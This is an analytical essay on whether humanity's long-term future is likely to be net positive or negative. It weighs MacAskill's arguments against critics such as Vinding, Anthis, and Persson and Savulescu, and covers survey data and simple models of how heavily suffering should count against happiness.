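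Human extinction would end farming but leave wild animals behind. If farmed animals have bad lives, that therefore counts against human survival, whereas bad lives among wild animals count in favor of it if humans would reduce the number of wild animals or one day improve their lives.

MacAskill also discusses goods other than wellbeing, such as political freedom and the natural world. The record is mixed here too, because democracy has spread while species have disappeared. But he thinks it most plausible that only wellbeing matters, so his argument depends little on these other goods.

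If animals count for much, then, the world may well be net negative today. MacAskill's optimism has to come from somewhere else.

### Eutopia and anti-eutopia

MacAskill is optimistic mainly because of what he calls an asymmetry in motivation. People raise children, cure diseases and make music at least partly because they think the results are good. When they do terrible things, they usually have some other goal. He says that even the worst atrocities have typically been side effects of other actions or means to other ends, and that sadists may have acted partly to keep power or signal status.

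He applies this to two extreme cases, the best possible future (*eutopia*) and the worst (*anti-eutopia*). Many people would want to fill the cosmos with long and happy lives, so it is easy to explain how a civilisation might do so. Explaining why anyone would fill it with misery is much harder, since realistic dystopias are usually optimized for some other goal. MacAskill concludes that eutopia is much more likely than anti-eutopia.

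MacAskill also concedes that the worst experiences people can have are much worse than the best ones are good, so the worst possible world is much worse than the best is good. He says this "gives grounds for pessimism". But he thinks the greater likelihood of eutopia matters more and gives "some reason" to think the expected value of the future is positive. As Plant notes in his review, this conclusion is speculative.

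The answer depends on how bad the worst outcome is, as it did with the gamble that a reader put to Ord. If anti-eutopia is 100 times as bad as eutopia is good, "much more likely" has to mean more than 100 times as likely. For someone who thinks no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, no ratio of probabilities would be enough.

The rarity of sadism in the general population is also only limited reassurance, because sadists may be more common among the people who could gain lasting power. People who enjoy dominating others have more reason than most to seek it. A single cruel ruler with a permanent hold on the world could produce an anti-eutopia that almost nobody wanted. MacAskill's notes credit earlier work by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann on malevolent leaders.

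### Terrible futures that nobody intends

Persson and Savulescu accept the asymmetry in motives but deny that it makes good futures more likely, because causing harm is much easier than producing benefits. Anyone with a car could kill many people today by driving into a crowd, but nobody can save as many on an ordinary day. Technology has produced weapons that could kill billions but nothing that could do a comparable amount of good. They think harm is easier because living bodies and societies need many parts to work together, so damage to any one part can bring down the whole system.

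Add the fact that people favor themselves and those close to them, and there are three ways to get a terrible future without wanting one:

- People harm others as a means to some smaller benefit for themselves.
- They harm others as a side effect of pursuing such benefits.
- They simply make mistakes, which will more often be harmful than helpful because there are more ways for things to go wrong.

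This seems right, but most of their examples involve destruction. Killing a crowd of people ends their good lives, and a nuclear war could end everyone's. Both would be great losses, but a dead world is worth about zero. For the future to be hugely negative, enormous numbers of beings must stay alive and keep suffering, which takes food or energy and a lot of organisation. Persson and Savulescu do argue that civilisation might survive a catastrophe in a damaged state, with people fighting over scarce resources and never recovering enough to make up for the suffering. But a ruined civilisation is unlikely to settle the galaxy, so it would add little to the total compared with the largest futures.

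Factory farming is a better example for them, although they set animals aside to keep things simple. It is stable, well organised and vast, and it keeps billions of animals in bad conditions because people want cheap meat, without anyone needing to want the suffering. If a spacefaring civilisation found an equally useful process that happened to involve suffering, it could run that process on a far larger scale while its members lived happily. MacAskill could reply that such suffering would be nowhere near as bad as suffering that someone had deliberately maximised. That reply would protect his claim about anti-eutopia but leave open how good or bad the future is on average.

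### The futures in between

Persson and Savulescu doubt that comparing the two extremes would settle the matter. If we look instead at slightly less good and slightly less bad futures, one of the bad ones might be the most likely of all.

Suppose eutopia is worth +100 and has a 1% chance, while anti-eutopia is worth −10,000 and has a chance of one in 100,000. Eutopia then contributes +1 to the expected value and anti-eutopia only −0.1, so comparing these two extremes strongly favors MacAskill's argument. But in this example, whether the total is positive depends on the remaining 99% of futures. If they are worth −2 on average, they contribute almost −2, and the expected value of the future is about −1.1. If they are worth +2 on average, it is about +2.9.

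MacAskill can accept the arithmetic, because he presents the two extremes only as a way to make some progress on a hard question. He could add that the extremes deserve special attention because they would be so much better or worse than other futures. A galaxy whose resources people use specifically to create happiness could contain far more of it than one where happiness is incidental. This is a fair point if eutopia has a decent chance, but if eutopia is very unlikely, the futures between the extremes matter again.

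There is some reason to worry about the middle, partly because of MacAskill's own account of why pain can be worse than pleasure is good. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a moment, but no single meal or mating can improve those chances nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. If so, life that nobody directs may tend to contain more suffering than happiness. Human expansion could spread such life to other planets along with what people intended to build there.

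If evolution is the reason pain can be so much worse than pleasure is good, the asymmetry might not apply to designed minds. Future people could give themselves pleasures as strong as the worst pains, or remove the worst pains. This would weaken the concession that poses the biggest problem for MacAskill's argument.

### Changing what people want

The possibility of redesigned minds is also a problem for MacAskill's forecast, which relies on what people want now. Over thousands or millions of years, people may alter their own motives. Persson and Savulescu hope they will, and argue that moral enhancement, including by biological means, is necessary to make people less partial and safeguard the future.

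But changes to the mind could build on each other in ways nobody planned. Suppose people modify themselves to feel less fear and regret, and this makes them a little more impulsive. More impulsive people then choose the next modification, and may go further than their parents would have. A government might make its citizens more conformist, and they might become more hostile to outsiders and pass that hostility on. If future people are digital, someone could make such changes by editing software and copying the result. After enough rounds, we might be able to infer very little from today's psychology about what anyone wants.

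This is a good reason to be less confident in MacAskill's forecast, but it isn't by itself a reason to expect a bad future, because altered motives could be kinder as well as crueller. He can also say that part of the asymmetry would survive, because almost any being that can feel and act has a reason to seek what is good for itself and avoid what is bad. But this only protects beings who have some power over their own lives, and it doesn't show that they will care about anyone else.

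In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, MacAskill discussed a more extreme version of this possibility. He said that AI systems might come to control the future and care about things that are very alien to us and perhaps have no moral value. He described this as an indefinite loss of value. Such a future would be worth roughly nothing, provided that the AI systems' projects didn't create beings who suffer.

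### Adding up the considerations

Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute, complains that existing defenses of optimism, including MacAskill's chapter, leave out many relevant arguments. He lists as many as he can on both sides. The arguments for optimism include historical progress, cooperation and the possibility that later generations will discover moral truths. Those against it include the record of harm to people and animals, the use of suffering as a threat, and the tendency of evolution to produce suffering.

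Anthis calls his version of MacAskill's argument "value through intent". Its premises are that technology lets people impose their will on more of the universe and that people want good more than bad. Anthis replies that small errors in what people aim for could have enormous effects once they have very powerful technology, and that companies and governments often fail to carry out anyone's intentions. He also shows that factory farming can be read in different ways. It looks unintended, since nobody wants the animals to suffer, which supports the claim that people mean well but also suggests that their good intentions have little effect. Yet people could end factory farming and choose not to, so he also lists it as evidence that human intentions cause harm.

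The value of the future also depends on whether the beings who can suffer will be able to protect themselves. If most future minds are small, strange and politically powerless, cooperation among the powerful won't help them, just as it doesn't help farmed animals now.

Anthis then scores each argument and adds up the scores using several methods. The total is highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% of the time and weakly positive 30% of the time. It is almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how often each result occurs when he combines his own subjective scores in different ways, not how likely the future is to be good or bad. He tells readers to take all such estimates "with golf balls of salt" and warns that many of the arguments overlap, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice.

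The list is more useful than the totals because it shows that MacAskill's asymmetry is one consideration among many, and that someone could accept it and still reasonably expect the future to be about neutral. Anthis also objects to Ord's fallback argument about keeping options open. The argument assumes that people will use those options well, which pessimists doubt, and a civilisation spread across the stars could not easily end itself.

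In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill said that he had "always thought" the future would be net positive, but that uncertainty about this was another reason to question the case for preventing extinction. He also said that longtermism doesn't depend on that case, because people can try to make the future better as well as longer. He has since become more doubtful about at least one route to a good future, in which people converge on the right values. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay in his *Better Futures* series, rejects the idea that present moral agreement and past moral progress are good grounds for expecting this convergence.

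## How much suffering would make the future net negative

MacAskill's case for optimism works only if happy lives can make up for miserable ones. Magnus Vinding objects that *What We Owe the Future* never justifies this assumption. In the surveys in chapter 9, people judge trade-offs within their own lives, mostly between everyday experiences. Vinding argues that even if they judge these correctly, it doesn't follow that one person's enjoyment can outweigh another's lifetime of torment. The problem grows with the size of the future, because even if extreme misery were rare, a large civilisation could contain trillions of miserable beings.

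MacAskill replied that the book doesn't discuss views on which some suffering outweighs any amount of happiness, but that he thinks they have major problems. He gave the example of someone who can either guarantee a trillion lives of bliss or remove a one in a trillion trillion trillion chance that a single miserable life will come into existence. These views seem to imply that the person should remove the risk, which MacAskill thinks is wrong. Vinding answered that the example mixes a question about value with a separate puzzle about tiny probabilities. If a lifetime of extreme torture were certain, he would prevent it rather than create any number of blissful lives.

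Vinding has a point, because tiny probabilities are also awkward for people who think value has no limit. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people in our solar system. If the best achievable value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is vastly better than a guarantee of this utopia. Many people will find this conclusion as hard to accept as MacAskill's example.

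MacAskill also has to deal with the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which, according to Vinding, MacAskill considers the strongest objection to his own view. It compares two worlds. The first is large, and everyone in it is very happy. The second has far more people in unrelieved agony, plus an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If barely good lives can outweigh agony, the second world is better once that population is large enough. Giving suffering extra weight doesn't avoid this conclusion, because if suffering counts ten times as much, the second world needs at most ten times as many barely good lives. Some suffering-focused critics expect the future to be a milder version of the second world, with astronomically many miserable lives among a much larger number of neutral and happy ones.

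### How people trade happiness against suffering

MacAskill's book cites a survey in which people were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. The survey was one of nine experiments, with 5,776 participants in total, in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022). The 157 Americans who took it imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neutral, then rated how adding one person would change it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one, about equally far from the midpoint of 4.

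Vinding points out that other experiments in the same study found an asymmetry. In three of them, participants imagined a world of happy and unhappy people and said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all:

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel as if falling in love | Feel as if being tortured | 76% | 3.1 |
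| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy, at explicitly equal intensity | 62% | 1.6 |

The first row has a flaw, since torture may be more intense than falling in love. The last row comes from an experiment in which researchers tried to fix this by telling 278 participants that an hour of the good experiences followed by an hour of the bad ones would be exactly neutral for the person living through them. The average answer was still well above 50%. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%, so a large minority weighed happiness and suffering equally.

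These ratios are a poor guide to how much weight suffering should get. For the four middle rows, Caviola and colleagues gave participants a scale on which very mild happiness was +1 and the worst suffering imaginable was −100. Someone who took those numbers literally and weighed happiness and suffering equally would want more than 99% of people to be happy in the third row and only about 1% in the fourth. The participants said 82% and 62%. Their answers changed with intensity, but far less than the scale implies, and they may mostly have felt that a sizeable majority of people should be happy.

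The answers also depend on the wording. Vinding cites a pilot for the same study in which 172 people considered pushing a button to create a world with some happy people and ten who suffer. The median participant wanted 100 happy people for each suffering one. In other experiments, participants preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average happiness, which hardly any philosopher would accept. So the study gives some evidence that people count suffering for more than happiness, but it can't establish how much more.

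### MacAskill's estimate of the weight

In a footnote to the introduction of *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill suggests counting suffering and other bads about 4 to 10 times as heavily as happiness and other goods. The range comes from draft work on moral uncertainty, and he doesn't explain there how he reached it. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, he had already listed the trade-off between suffering and happiness among the questions that moral uncertainty affects.

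Ord argued that giving suffering extra weight makes little sense without a common unit. MacAskill's estimate can largely avoid this objection. Suppose we choose units so that, for a classical utilitarian, one unit of happiness balances one of suffering. A weight of 4 then means that, averaged across the moral views one finds plausible, four units of happiness balance one of suffering. Nobody has to believe a theory on which suffering counts exactly four times as much. Ord is unlikely to object to averaging itself, since *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) devotes a chapter to "maximizing expected choiceworthiness", which means ranking acts by their average value across moral theories.

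Ord's objection about trades that benefit everyone still applies, because some of those trades would count as bad with a weight of 4. MacAskill could reply that the extra weight applies only when one person suffers and another benefits, but that restriction isn't in the footnote.

The average also depends on how we compare units between theories. Someone might be 90% confident in a theory that gives suffering a weight of 1 and 10% confident in one that gives it a weight of 50. If a unit of happiness is equally good on both theories, the average weight is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9, which is within MacAskill's range. If instead a unit of suffering is equally bad on both, happiness is worth 1 on the first theory and 0.02 on the second. The average value of happiness is then 0.902, so the weight of suffering is 1 / 0.902, or about 1.1.

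*No Easy Eutopia* gives some support to the second method. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that classical utilitarians and strict negative utilitarians plausibly agree about how bad suffering is, and disagree only about whether happiness is good. They also show how much the method matters by comparing two options:

- The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction.
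- The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

Moorhouse and MacAskill divide their confidence equally among three utilitarian views. On one of them, the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. If the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views, the ambitious option is far worse than extinction. If we instead match the views in pairs, wherever two of them seem to agree, the ambitious option is far better than the safe one. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these comparisons "very thorny" and draw no firm conclusion, so a range as narrow as 4 to 10 probably understates the uncertainty.

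### The break-even point

In a simple model, a civilisation spends a share *b* of its resources on the worst bads, which have weight *w*, and the rest on the best goods. The value of the future, as a fraction of the best possible, is then (1 − *b*) − *wb*, which is negative when *b* exceeds 1/(1 + *w*). If the goods are only a tenth as good as they could be, this threshold falls to 0.1/(0.1 + *w*).

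| Weight of bads | Break-even share with the best goods | Break-even share with goods a tenth as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the same resources can produce as much bad as good. If suffering takes fewer resources to produce, the break-even shares are lower.

MacAskill's weights leave plenty of room for error if the future contains the best goods, but he doesn't expect it to. In *No Easy Eutopia*, he and Moorhouse argue that most ways of using resources are far worse than the very best ones, and that a future can go wrong in many respects at once. Their toy model multiplies several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 3% of the maximum. The model illustrates how a civilisation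 could miss most of the possible value, but because none of its factors can be negative, it can't be used to estimate how likely the future is to be worse than extinction.

An optimist can object that the right-hand column unfairly combines mediocre goods with the worst bads. If nobody is trying to create suffering, the bads should be mediocre too, and if they are a tenth as bad as possible, the break-even shares return to 20% and 9.1%. Some suffering-focused critics reply that disvalue is simpler than value, since a good life may need autonomy, friendship, knowledge and much else, while intense pain is terrible by itself. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks a world of mindless pleasure isn't very good, but a world of intense physical pain is very bad. This reply has some force for people who think a good life takes more than pleasure, but much less for hedonists.

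Threats could produce the worst bads even if no one wanted those bads for their own sake. *Convergence and Compromise* presents trade between groups with different values as a source of hope, but treats threats as a problem for it. If one group cares deeply about suffering, another could threaten to create some unless it gets what it wants, and carry out the threat if the first group refuses. Suppose 1% of resources went to executed threats and the rest to the best goods. The future would be worth 98% of the maximum if bads had a weight of 1, between 89% and 95% on MacAskill's weights, and −1% if the weight were 100. If the goods were only a tenth as good, a weight of 10 would put the total just below zero.

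Suffering may not be the only bad to count. Knutsson (2022) argues that six kinds of acts and traits are bad in themselves, apart from their consequences:

- harming others;
- exposing others to risks of harm;
- enabling suffering in order to bring about supposed goods;
- ignoring harm in order to bring about supposed goods;
- believing that an outcome can be good despite extreme misery;
- not being pained by other people's misery.

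Knutsson applies this to animals, aliens and artificial beings as well as humans. He thinks an animal that kills to survive is worse off for being a killer, even though it does nothing morally wrong. He also thinks such acts and traits would be common in a civilisation that settled space, because the people who built it would have to take risks on others' behalf and put expansion ahead of relieving misery. Even their blissful descendants would have this problem, because there will probably be suffering somewhere in the universe, and they will either be indifferent to it, which is bad, or pained by it, which is unpleasant.

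A natural objection is that we should also count kindness and courage, which might be good in themselves. Knutsson answers that there is an ideal way to act, and that falling short of it makes the world worse while meeting it adds nothing positive. He also thinks no amount of kindness could make up for the most monstrous acts. Someone who doesn't already hold an asymmetric view has little reason to accept either reply. In the paper, Knutsson argues only that bad acts and traits make the future look worse than it otherwise would. He also believes that those already occurring today are enough to make the future bad, but he doesn't argue for that.

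### When goods have a ceiling and bads don't

People who dislike gambling a utopia on a 0.001% chance of something bigger can say there is a limit to how much value humanity can add. The implications for suffering depend on when we apply the limit.

We could apply the ceiling to the total value of the goods, then subtract the bads. Suppose common-sense utopia around one star is half as good as any future could be, and one star's worth of bads is equally bad. A civilisation that filled the 10²² stars within reach would get almost the full value from its goods. But if the bads have no limit, two stars' worth would cancel all of that value. For the future to be net positive, the civilisation would have to keep its bads below about two parts in 10²². Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this perhaps the least implausible kind of view with a ceiling. They doubt that bads have a floor, because if they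 did, a few small goods could justify adding vast suffering to a sufficiently terrible world.

Alternatively, we could subtract the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling. A huge civilisation could then contain a lot of suffering and still be close to the best possible. But if there is no floor, or a very low one, the view may favor extinction because of the risk of a terrible future. If the best future is worth 1 and the worst −10,000, a chance of the worst greater than one in 10,001 makes survival worse than extinction in expectation, even if the best future is the only other possibility.

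Moorhouse and MacAskill think views that put a ceiling on the value of humanity's contribution have serious flaws. On such views, one gamble can rank above another even when the second gives the universe as a whole an equal or better chance of reaching every level of value. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe instead, humanity's contribution is so small in comparison that its value is roughly proportional to the resources it uses, so the ceiling makes little practical difference.

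Someone who thinks human expansion would be bad could still prefer it because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note, aliens might settle our part of the universe if humans don't, and might do worse. Let *p* be the probability that someone else settles it after human extinction. On this reasoning alone, human survival is better only if the replacement would be more than 1/*p* times as bad as human expansion. Nobody has good evidence about *p* or about how much worse the replacement would be, but if *p* were 25%, the replacement would have to be more than four times as bad.

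### Why MacAskill still favors the upside

MacAskill suspects that work to capture more of the possible good is generally a higher priority than work on s-risks. He gives three reasons in the same footnote: the weight of bads isn't enormous, he expects people to create bads less often than they miss opportunities to create goods, and s-risks are hard to reduce. On the last point, he notes that many people who focus on s-risks have concluded that they are "clueless". He is "far from certain", and in the main text he says that s-risks might be the top priority, depending on one's values and how much anyone can do about them.

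MacAskill's conclusion about priorities could be right even if the future is net negative. Suppose a civilisation spends 5% of its resources on the best goods, 1% on the worst bads and 94% on things of no value. If the bads are weighted 4 times as heavily as the goods, this future is worth 0.05 − 0.04 = +0.01. If they are weighted 10 times as heavily, it is worth 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. Whether this future is better than extinction therefore depends on which weight in MacAskill's range is right. With either weight, eliminating the bads would gain at most 0.10, while turning the wasted resources into the best goods would gain 0.94. MacAskill's claim that missed goods are more common than bads supports working to increase the goods, but it doesn't show that the goods people actually create will outweigh the bads.

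The sign of the future's value matters much more for work against extinction. In MacAskill's main example, the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving civilisation achieves 10% of the best feasible value. Eliminating the risk of extinction would gain 20% × 10% = 2% of that value, while making the future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. If a surviving civilisation were instead worth −5%, eliminating the risk of extinction would lose 1%. MacAskill points out that a world that only narrowly avoids extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated or poorly directed, so the futures such work saves may be worse than average.
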